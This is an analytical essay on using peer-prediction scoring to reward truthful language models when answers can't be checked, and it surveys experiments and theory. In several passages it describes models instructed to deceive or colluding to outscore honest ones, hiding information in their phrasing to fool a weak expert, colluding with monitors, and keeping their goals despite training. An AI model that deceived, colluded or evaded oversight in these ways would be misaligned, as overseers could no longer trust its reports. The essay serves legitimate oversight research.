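A puzzle from Qiu and colleagues' slides illustrates why they expected this. It asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Many people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict an answer of four. A better-informed participant should therefore help the expert more. The theorem doesn't imply this, so testing it required an experiment.

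### Why a weaker expert may be harder to deceive

In another set of tests, the participants were copies of a single model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues measured how well a participant's score predicted which instructions it had received.

The peer-prediction scores were most informative when the expert was much weaker than the participants, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. By contrast, a model judge's marks predicted honesty worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Adding participants made the peer-prediction scores more informative, as did adding experts, provided the smaller experts had more weight.

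Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A juror who can't solve the case has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a great deal and a deceptive one does a lot of damage, which widens the gap between their scores.

The example of the two checkers supports this reasoning. At even odds, if the expert trusts the source but knows nothing about the proof, the source expects 0.39 bits more for telling the truth than for lying. The difference falls to 0.22 bits if the expert has also examined the proof and is right 80% of the time, and to 0.03 bits if it is right 95% of the time.

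This calculation assumes that even an expert with little information about the proof has an accurate estimate of how reliable the other answers are. A small language model may lack such an estimate, so a weaker expert isn't always better. The explanation also requires an honest target, because a deceptive source may be more helpful when the target is deceptive.

To test whether the score only measured resemblance to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues used an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different developers, so that honest answers had no majority. Weaker experts again did better. They found the same trend with MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

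All of these models are far weaker than today's leading systems. The tests covered particular size ratios between models of that generation, so they don't establish that a small expert could score a frontier model's answer to a problem that no person can solve.

### When deception or error scores better

Other results are less favourable. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them.

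The result with two honest and two deceptive participants is striking because similarity between participants alone would not have favoured either side. Each participant faced one other of its own kind and two of the opposite kind.

A smaller expert with 360 million parameters did better. It still favoured honesty when two copies were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. The researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored if it alone had switched instructions. In that comparison, honesty scored higher overall for every mixture. This is encouraging because the incentive to be honest depends on what a participant would gain or lose by switching. But the deceptive copies were instructed to be convincing, not to agree on the same falsehood, so the test doesn't cover the coordination that training could teach.

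Qiu and colleagues also compared scores with the correctness of individual answers. The participants were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the next table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises exactly in step with correctness, and a negative correlation means that wrong answers tend to score higher:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency method | Model judge |
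|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With small models, peer prediction did better than a judge, but the largest judge had the best result in the table. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which they say gives low values even when the score separates right from wrong perfectly. This explains only a small part of the shortfall, because the correlation would still be about 0.80 if the scores followed a normal distribution and every right answer scored above every wrong one, with equal numbers of each.

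The juror comparison doesn't explain the negative value either. It implies that honest and deceptive sources should earn similar scores when the expert is strong, not that wrong answers should earn more. Wrong answers may earn more because a strong expert learns more about the target's answer from them than from right ones. Suppose the expert always knows the right answer. Half of the questions are misleading, and the source and the target each get those wrong 80% of the time and the rest wrong 10% of the time. A wrong answer from the source suggests that the question is misleading, which makes the target more likely to be wrong too. The source then earns 0.22 bits on average for a wrong answer and 0.16 for a right one.

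The results also varied by subject. The researchers averaged the scores and the accuracy of each of the three Llama models in each subject area. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These averages can hide errors on individual questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that participants' priors may differ less in science and mathematics, which would help the method resist deception there.

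In a further test, one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the participants. This rate did not rise steadily with the expert's size. Averaged over six participant models, it was 73% with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert from the Qwen family, 58% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

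The theorem can't explain any success in this test. An expert with consistent probabilities gives two participants equal scores, leaving aside rounds in which a participant is scored against itself. Any difference in scores must therefore come from inconsistent forecasts, and nothing guarantees that these will favour honesty.

Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several candidate experts on a small set of questions with known answers and choosing the best. This is sensible, since the results depend so much on the expert. But the designer then has to trust that the chosen expert will also work on questions people can't check.

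### Models that grade one another's verdicts

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model, the generator, answers a batch of questions. Three others, the discriminators, each judge every answer as correct or incorrect. Kong's determinant score rewards each discriminator for how its verdicts relate to the others' verdicts, and the method repeatedly adjusts the probability of each verdict to increase this reward. The generator is rewarded when the majority verdict matches what it was aiming for, normally a correct answer. The method does not change any model's weights.

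All the models had about 7 billion parameters. In the experiments, the discriminators went through ten rounds of adjustment on batches of eight questions. Chen and colleagues compared the result with four other ways of choosing an answer:

- choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability
- choosing the answer that the model considers most likely to be correct
- multiplying these two probabilities
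- the consensus game, in which a generator and one discriminator adjust to each other until they agree

They applied each method to the same three models and took a majority vote. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice tests of school science (ARC), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Test | Best of the four other methods | Best single discriminator before adjustment | Peer Elicitation Games |
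|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 10% over the strongest alternative on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The gains are 9.0 and 10.8 percentage points, respectively. However, on three of the four tests the best discriminator alone was more accurate than all the alternatives, because a majority vote let two weaker models outvote it. The gains over that discriminator are 4.1 points on ARC-Challenge, 8.0 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Easy. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, every method scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the gain there means little.

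Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators' behaviour converges to a truthful equilibrium, but only if it starts and stays close to truthful reporting. They suggest starting with a model already fine-tuned to report truthfully and limiting how far each update can move it. This may be reasonable for models that are mostly honest to begin with, but the proof is less useful to a designer who doubts that they are, because it assumes much of the truthfulness it is meant to establish.

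The proof also assumes that the reward is concave near the truth, meaning that its graph curves downwards like a hilltop. The determinant score doesn't have this shape. Let a be the probability that a discriminator reports "correct" after finding an answer correct, and b the probability that it does so after finding an answer incorrect. If the other discriminators' strategies stay fixed, its expected reward is proportional to

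(a − b)².

The reward is highest when a − b is 1 (truth) or −1 (swapping), and zero when a equals b. Its graph curves upwards everywhere, including near the truth. A discriminator that starts with a greater than b would still move towards the truth, and one that starts with a less than b would move towards swapping. So the outcome may be good, but this proof doesn't establish that.

There is a further problem with calling the result truthful. The method adjusts each discriminator's verdict separately for every question and answer, while Kong's guarantee requires one reporting rule for all questions. Take two answers in the same half of a batch. If a discriminator calls them correct with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and its peer does so with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the expected determinant for these two is

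(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂).

If the peer's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the determinant for the other half is positive, the discriminator gets a higher reward by raising p₁ and lowering p₂, regardless of its own assessment of the answers. The reward therefore trains it to agree with its peer on each question.

The results fit this explanation. On MMLU, the three discriminators started at 42%, 46% and 63% accuracy and all finished at 68 or 69%. They also finished close together on both ARC tests. Chen and colleagues describe the strongest discriminator as initially the weakest, but in their own figures it started ahead on three of the four tests. Pooling several models' opinions may well improve accuracy, but it is different from giving each model a reason to report what it found.

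The generator's reward reintroduces a judge, which is now a panel of three discriminators. If two of them accept a false answer, the generator receives the same reward as for a true one. If each discriminator is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same errors. In the experiments, one of the discriminators was the same model as the generator. Chen and colleagues criticise the consensus game because a generator and a discriminator can agree on a falsehood, but a generator and a majority of discriminators can too.

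### Four models reviewing code

The Bayesian Truth Serum can also combine models' answers without training them. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items and compared several versions of the serum with a majority vote. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote. A test of 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

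Liu checked the difference with a McNemar test, which uses only the items on which two methods disagree. The reported p-values range from 0.0039 to 0.031, which an exact test gives when two methods disagree on six to nine items and the majority vote is right on all of them. The disadvantage was therefore consistent but involved very few items.

The serum did better than majority voting on calibration, which measures whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Its average calibration error was 21 to 32% lower. Liu attributes both results to the serum pulling extreme judgements towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but sometimes changes a right verdict to a wrong one.

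Liu also argues that the serum's assumptions don't suit language models. The models learned from largely the same data, so their errors are not independent. They don't choose answers strategically, and when they state a confidence, they are producing likely text rather than reporting coherent beliefs. This last point applies to any mechanism that relies on a model to state a forecast in words, but not to Qiu and colleagues' expert, whose probabilities the researchers calculated directly. Liu didn't train the models on their scores, so the study shows how well the serum combines votes, but not whether it would make a model more honest.

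### Training on a group of a model's own answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained models on the serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when the model would otherwise answer differently. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the same model. Each response contained an answer and a forecast of how common the answer "true" would be, and the serum scored the responses against one another. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

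The participants here are samples from one model, so their average opinion is used in place of the truth. If the model is usually right but sometimes changes its answer to agree with the user, rewarding its underlying opinion makes it more accurate. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if the underlying opinion is wrong, the reward preserves the error.

They used 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion, and kept 100 for the final test. They measured how often a model changed its answer when the opinion was present. For SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, this fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The table shows what happened to the same model under different rewards, in percentage points:

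| Reward | Change in how often answers flipped | Change in accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Small-group version (Witkowski and Parkes) | +11 | −13 |
| Small-group version with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

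The full serum did almost as well as training on known answers. It cost about 80 times as much as the simplest alternative, which is to train directly on correct answers to questions that include a user's opinion. That method reduced flips to 1%, but it requires knowing the correct answers.

The other rows are hard to reconcile with the theory. The prediction score doesn't depend on whether a response says "true" or "false", yet rewarding it alone worked nearly as well as the full serum, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why. The small-group version has the stronger guarantee for a finite number of participants, but it made sycophancy worse. The researchers suggest that the full serum and the Peer Truth Serum helped because they give higher rewards for rarer answers. The small-group version may also have failed because it compares each response with only two others, making its scores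 noisier. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Training on the information score alone led the model to give the same answer to every question. This can happen when the forecasts are wrong. For example, if 90% of the responses say "true" but every response forecast that 70% would, a response that says "true" earns log₂(0.9/0.7) = +0.36 bits, and one that says "false" earns log₂(0.1/0.3) = −1.58 bits. Training then pushes the group further towards "true". The prediction score would normally remove this reward by correcting the forecasts, but without that score the forecasts can stay wrong. Once all the responses are the same, they all receive the same score, which gives training no basis for changing any of them.

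The full serum didn't always prevent this. On Phi-3-mini, accuracy on the questions used to monitor training reached 84% with the opinion present, but the model then began giving every question the same answer, which is right about half the time. A model that always says "true" never changes its answer, so the automatic rule for choosing the best version picked the collapsed one. Although training on the serum needed no known answers, Mytsyk and colleagues had to look at the correct answers to detect the failure and choose an earlier version.

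On the other three models tested, the serum did not significantly change how often answers flipped on the true-or-false questions. One of them had little room for improvement, since it flipped only 10% of the time before training. All five models had 3 to 4 billion parameters.

A simpler approach rewards a model for giving the most common answer among its own samples. Mytsyk and colleagues cite test-time reinforcement learning, introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, which uses this reward to improve reasoning. Unanimous agreement earns the highest possible reward under this rule but nothing under the serum. The experiments with Phi-3-mini and the information score show that a model's answers can still become unanimous when unanimity earns no reward. Mytsyk and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that polling language models doesn't consistently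 improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the models share.

### Scoring models that argue

None of these experiments used peer prediction to score debaters who had read and answered each other's arguments. Qiu and colleagues had participants answer separately and told the expert so in the prompt. Chen and colleagues' discriminators influenced one another only through their rewards. Liu's comparison used votes and forecasts. Mytsyk and colleagues' 64 responses came from separate runs of the same model.

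*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to written criticism, which is closer to what debaters produce. It uses a language model to estimate the mutual information between two written judgements, such as two reviews of the same research paper. On two datasets with human ratings, these scores agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o's marks did. Rewording or lengthening a judgement could inflate GPT-4o's marks, but had less effect on the mutual-information score. This is useful for scoring speeches, since a debater could otherwise gain by talking more. But the score needs another judgement for comparison, and a debater who expects that judgement to contain a mistake could score higher by repeating the mistake.

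Another method might help when debaters have read the same transcript. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* deals with workers who are supposed to label data themselves but copy a language model's labels instead. It measures how much two workers agree beyond what the model's labels can explain, so copying earns little. A designer could discount agreement that comes from a debate transcript in the same way, but honest reports might then earn very little too, as in the earlier example with an expert that had read the transcript.

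The closest thing to an argument in these training experiments is a second test by Mytsyk and colleagues, in which the model takes a position and a scripted user disagrees with it over several turns. The researchers combined this with two other kinds of conversation, about stereotypes and false assumptions, and counted how many turns passed before the model gave way. The average rose for all five models, and the increase was statistically significant for three. But in the conversations about a disputed position, they counted a turn as successful if the model repeated its first answer, so a model would lose marks for accepting a sound objection and correcting its mistake.

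## Questions no human can check: where the guarantees are expected to fail

Researchers tested the scores described above mostly on questions with known answers, because they need an answer key to tell whether a score rewards the truth. They can't do this for questions that no human can check, so the reasons to expect failure there are mostly theoretical. The main exception is that different models tend to make the same mistakes, which several teams have measured on ordinary test questions.

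Judges do badly on such questions too, so peer prediction could be useful without being reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. It estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system rated 400 points above its overseer. This estimate is also an extrapolation, based on debates about questions with known answers.

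### A debater that knows more than its peers

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and a debater's peers all give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions. The debater knows both the right answer and the popular one. Under the source, target and expert design, with an expert that understands how each kind of report relates to the target's, the debater's average payment in bits is:

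| What the debater reports | Target gives the popular answer | Target also knows the truth and reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The popular answer | 1 | 0.28 |
| The truth | 0.28 | 1 |
| Both, labelled | 1 | 1 |

The popular answer removes all uncertainty about what an ordinary peer will say, which is worth 1 bit. The truth matches the popular answer on only 80% of questions. An expert that hears the truth is still uncertain about the target by

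−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits,

so the truth earns 0.28. If the debater can give only one answer, telling the truth pays better only when more than half of its targets tell the truth as well.

The best reply is that the debater can report both that the answer is "yes" and that the others will say "no". This full report also earns 1 bit, in line with the theorem for language models.

But honesty only ties for the highest score, because once the expert knows the popular answer, the rest of the report doesn't help it predict an ordinary peer. The debater could flip a coin instead of stating the truth and still get 1 bit. It could also present the popular answer as the truth and the truth as the popular answer, and an expert used to this convention would forecast equally well. The designer would then have two answers and couldn't tell from the score which is true. If finding the truth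 takes any effort, the debater does better by not looking for it.

In slides about their method, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant generally has no incentive to report something that none of its peers knows. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. Their rolling-circle puzzle shows how widely people can share a mistake. It appeared in 1982 on the SAT, an American university admission test, and the person who set the question got the answer wrong.

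### Reporting what people would believe

The same difficulty arises in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people can't see the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and a component called the reporter answers people's questions about what is really happening. With some plans, the camera would still show the diamond after a thief had taken it.

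A reporter that translates the system's knowledge into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, would report that the diamond is gone. A human simulator would instead predict what a person watching the video would believe, and report that the diamond is safe. People can provide training answers only for situations they understand, and the two reporters agree in those situations, so training gives no clear reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. If people's answers contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

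Peer prediction can add to this pressure. In the example above, a debater limited to one answer scores 1 bit for simulating its peers and 0.28 bits for translating what it knows. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues also suggest including people among the participants, to represent human preferences and make collusion harder. Including people would reward models for predicting human mistakes as well as human knowledge.

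One response is to ask many related questions and penalise contradictions, since a false account may be harder to keep consistent than a true one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy always passes such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They call their argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might still make honest translation need much less computation than simulation.

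Another response is to reward a participant for predicting others while being hard to predict itself. This would reward the strong debater's extra knowledge, but Qiu and colleagues point out that it would equally reward random answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reject a similar idea for the same reason. The organisation, where Christiano and colleagues did their work, received 197 proposed solutions to the problem. Some of these would reward reporters whose answers varied more, but a reporter could satisfy this rule by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

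All of this is theoretical argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method fails, without estimating how likely that case is. A real model might still learn to translate because that is easier than simulating a person.

### Errors that models share

The evidence on shared mistakes is much more direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had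 different architectures.

Later studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers.

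An average correlation can also understate how often all models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions and found that all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of one set and 3.0% of the other. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 0.11% and 0.50%. The counts are small (16 of 480 questions and 6 of 200), but comparing models with one another is least likely to reveal an error on these questions.

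Shared errors break the assumption that participants' findings are independent given the truth. Suppose two checkers each judge 80% of proofs correctly, and half the proofs are valid. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, they agree on 75% of proofs instead of 68%, and the expected reward for a truthful checker rises from 0.096 to 0.184 bits. Now suppose one checker learns to avoid half its mistakes, and its remaining errors are independent of the other's. It judges 90% of proofs correctly, but the two agree on only 74%, and its expected reward is 0.173 bits. Training on this reward would therefore favour the less accurate version of the checker.

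Honest reporting can still be an equilibrium on these questions under the theorem for language models, but a higher reward no longer means a better answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum loses its guarantee because its proof requires independence. Liu objected to using it with language models partly for this reason.

One good objection to these measurements is that some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers to faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the test. This would make agreement between models more informative than the answer key suggests, but faulty questions can't explain why a majority vote would score below the best single model on the same key.

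The other objection is that some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would often choose the same ones. That matters for a study of how similar models are internally. But in peer prediction, a tempting wrong option leads models to make the same error, which raises the reward for being wrong regardless of why the option is tempting.

### Copies of one model

Independent errors are least plausible when the debaters are two copies of one model, as they are in many debate designs.

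*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 LLM answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, collected by students who sampled each model 50 times per question. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found that it consistently gave a wrong answer.

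GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and the students ran it without asking it to reason step by step. Such reasoning cut the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on high-agreement questions from 39% to 28%. Agreement also remained a weak sign of correctness throughout the study. Ding's results show that repeated agreement can come from a stable mistake, but for these reasons they don't predict how often a current model will be confidently wrong.

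*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why more samples don't solve this. In the study, small models gave rough numerical estimates. On one data set, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. But once the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, answers from the same model were almost unrelated. Samples from one model are therefore close to independent given the question, but the theorems that assume independence need it given the truth. A model's consistent error on a question will recur in every sample.

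Debate between copies of the same model can bring out knowledge the model didn't use when it first answered, because an opponent rewarded for finding a flaw may notice one the model missed. But debate can't expose a misconception when neither copy knows anything that contradicts it. If both copies honestly report that misconception, a peer-prediction score rewards them for agreeing.

### Arguments the expert cannot follow

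An answer to a hard technical question may take pages of reasoning. Qiu and colleagues score the whole text, typically 300 to 1,000 words in their experiments, and say the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the text. They see this as a strength, since the method can assess an argument as well as a conclusion. But a small expert that can't follow the argument may still predict the target's wording better after reading the source's text.

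A yes-or-no conclusion can add at most 1 bit to the payment. If shared notation and phrases make each word of a 500-word target only 0.01 bits easier to predict from the source's answer, the payment rises by 5 bits. The source could then earn more by choosing familiar wording than by getting the conclusion right.

Some evidence suggests that style doesn't fully explain the results so far. The earlier answers in the expert's prompt can already show the expert some of the target's habits, and the method worked with participants from three model families. Rewording also affected Xu and colleagues' mutual-information score less than it affected GPT-4o's marks.

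However, the instruction to deceive may change a model's style. Three quarters of the stored answers in Qiu and colleagues' training experiment came from honest participants, so rewarding the typical features of honest answers could have steered the model back to its earlier behaviour without the expert judging any content. The training's small effect on an ordinary Llama model fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would reword an argument without changing its content, then reverse one essential step while keeping the style, and compare how much each change affects the score.

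Training could also teach participants to exploit the wording deliberately. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI, which is close to how the source is rewarded. It objected that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. To limit this, a designer could have another model paraphrase every answer before scoring or restrict participants to short answers, and also penalise inconsistency. Participants might still send information through harmless-looking details. In the Center's extreme example, a reporter sends it through claims about the far side of the moon, which nothing else in its answers contradicts.

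The organisation thought the proposal most plausible when the second AI had limited computing power, because it would then struggle to decode a complicated message. This supports Qiu and colleagues' preference for weak experts. But a weak expert is also less able to follow a difficult argument, so the limitation that protects it from hidden messages may also keep it from rewarding the argument's content. Strong opponents may not help either, since an obfuscated argument can be too hard for anyone to refute.

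### Choosing an expert without an answer key

Qiu and colleagues suggest testing candidate experts on questions with known answers, and researchers who study model judges give similar advice. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate the measured error rates for each pair of judge and model.

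These tests need enough questions with known answers. Suppose a designer has 50 checked proofs and six candidate experts, none of which can tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Each would favour the right answer about half the time, but the best of the six would be right about 59% of the time by luck. With 370 checked proofs, the best would be right about 53% of the time, and a useful expert would be easier to recognise.

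Reference solutions are scarce for new mathematics that AI systems write in ordinary prose. If a 2026 system produces a long proof of an open conjecture, nobody has an official solution to compare it with, and only a few specialists may be able to referee it. A flaw might go unnoticed even if several models endorse the proof.

If someone translates a proof into a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step mechanically. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but they don't need to trust a debater, a judge or a group of peers about the steps. Peer prediction adds little in that case. It would be useful for unformalised proofs, but there the designer can't easily tell whether peer prediction works.

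A designer could choose an expert using formalised proofs and then apply it to proofs that have not been formalised. This is the best available answer to the problem, but it assumes that the expert will perform similarly on both. The formalised proofs may be shorter, or come from areas where mathematicians have already formalised the background results. An expert could learn which mistakes are common in those proofs and still prefer wrong arguments in others. The earlier results, which were good in mathematics and poor in general knowledge, are a reason to check each field separately.

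### What the UK research agenda asks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes several of these problems in its research agenda. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asks economists under what assumptions debate protocols fail when an AI system has its own objective and chooses what to reveal. It also asks for a precise definition of the independence that safety methods need when they rely on several models. This matters because the measurements above show that models can share errors even when they are independent given the question or come from different companies.

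Every theorem in this field assumes that participants want the payment. Most economic models treat a participant's goals as fixed, but training changes an AI system's goals in response to its behaviour, and a system that knows this may act to avoid the change. AISI also asks how such awareness would alter the debate game. A model that preferred to keep its present goals might give up some reward, or give the answers that training favours without adopting the goals its designers intended. Peer prediction does not protect against either.

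The agenda also covers how to prevent collusion between AI agents and the systems that monitor them. AI systems may be able to make credible commitments by showing each other their code or reasoning, and they may coordinate in unexpected ways without communicating. The agenda also covers what to reward when stating a probability changes that probability, as a forecast can in a market that pays out at its own final price. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a forum version of this part of the agenda, describes a fund of over £15 million for research on AI control and alignment.

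AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* considers oversight without human labels. Its main example is a 2025 method by Wen and colleagues that searches for labels that predict one another well and contain few contradictions. Training on these labels worked nearly as well as training on human supervision. AISI asks whether such a method could correct a model that starts out misaligned and distinguish aligned solutions from misaligned ones. It also warns that some such methods could cause misalignment.

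It also asks how to find the questions on which an answer should be consistent. The rolling circle shows why this is difficult. Someone who divides the two radii can answer every version of the puzzle consistently and predict the answers of others who make the same mistake. Their rule implies that a coin rolling around an identical coin turns once, but anyone with two coins can see that it turns twice. A consistency check exposes the error only if someone thinks to include that case. AISI says nobody knows whether consistency on any fixed number of problems ensures consistency overall.

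### Mixing different models

Using models from different companies is the easiest way to seek independent errors, but it may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the smaller leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the larger one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, contrary to its expectation that a model from another family would share fewer errors with the judge it was auditing.

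Some models differ more than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. A designer should therefore look for differences in behaviour rather than assume that models from different companies differ.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose diverse participants without an answer key. They compress two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, and treat the models as more similar if the combined text compresses well. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, their index of shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, where zero is the level expected by chance.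 Comparing the meanings of the answers did not separate the pairs in this way. The compression result is the most useful measured result for this purpose, but about half the excess shared failure remained even among the most different pairs. They also needed known answers to show that the measure predicts failures, so its value on uncheckable questions is still an inference.

### Giving participants different information

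A designer could instead vary what the participants see. One copy of a model might read a proof while another tests the theorem on numerical examples. A subtle gap in the proof wouldn't affect the numerical tests, so some of the copies' errors would have separate causes. This might work better than giving the same proof to two companies' models, but that is inferred from how errors arise rather than measured. Both copies could still misunderstand the theorem in the same way.

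Whether truthfulness is rewarded also depends on what the expert has seen. In the shared-misconception example, suppose the designer collects the popular answer from ordinary models and shows it to the expert before its opening forecast. Repeating that answer then earns nothing. The truth also earns nothing when the target is an ordinary peer, but it earns 0.72 bits when the target knows the truth and reports it. If one in ten targets does, the truth earns 0.07 bits on average, so honesty no longer needs a majority of informed peers to earn more than the popular answer.

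This method works only if the informed participants share the truth and share nothing else that earns more. A more sophisticated misconception that they all hold would be rewarded in the same way, as would any easily obtained signal hidden from the expert. The designer has removed the reward for a known popular mistake, but has no equivalent way to remove it for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

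### Checking some of the answers

Occasional verified questions provide information that peers can't. They are especially valuable where the common answer is wrong, because those questions separate a debater that reports the truth from one that imitates its peers. The reward for being right must still outweigh the reward for imitation. Suppose the designer checks 5% of answers, pays for correctness on those, and uses the peer-prediction score on the rest. In the shared-misconception example, a debater limited to one answer gives up 0.72 bits by telling the truth on each unchecked question and gains only on the fifth of checked questions where the popular answer is wrong. The payment for a correct checked answer must therefore exceed

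(0.95 × 0.72) / (0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 69 bits.

If unchecked answers earn a flat fee, any positive payment for correctness would favour the truth, in line with Gao and colleagues' result on limited checks. Peer prediction could still help decide which answers to check, but it would not set the payments for the others.

Debaters also mustn't be able to tell which questions the designer can verify. Otherwise they could answer those correctly and imitate popular beliefs on the rest, much like the human simulator. For mathematics, the designer could collect all the answers first, then pay specialists to formalise a random sample of the proofs. That would be slow, and some proofs might be too difficult to formalise. If those proofs were also the most likely to contain shared mistakes, and debaters could recognise them in advance, the checks would give debaters little incentive to be truthful where the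 designer most needed it.
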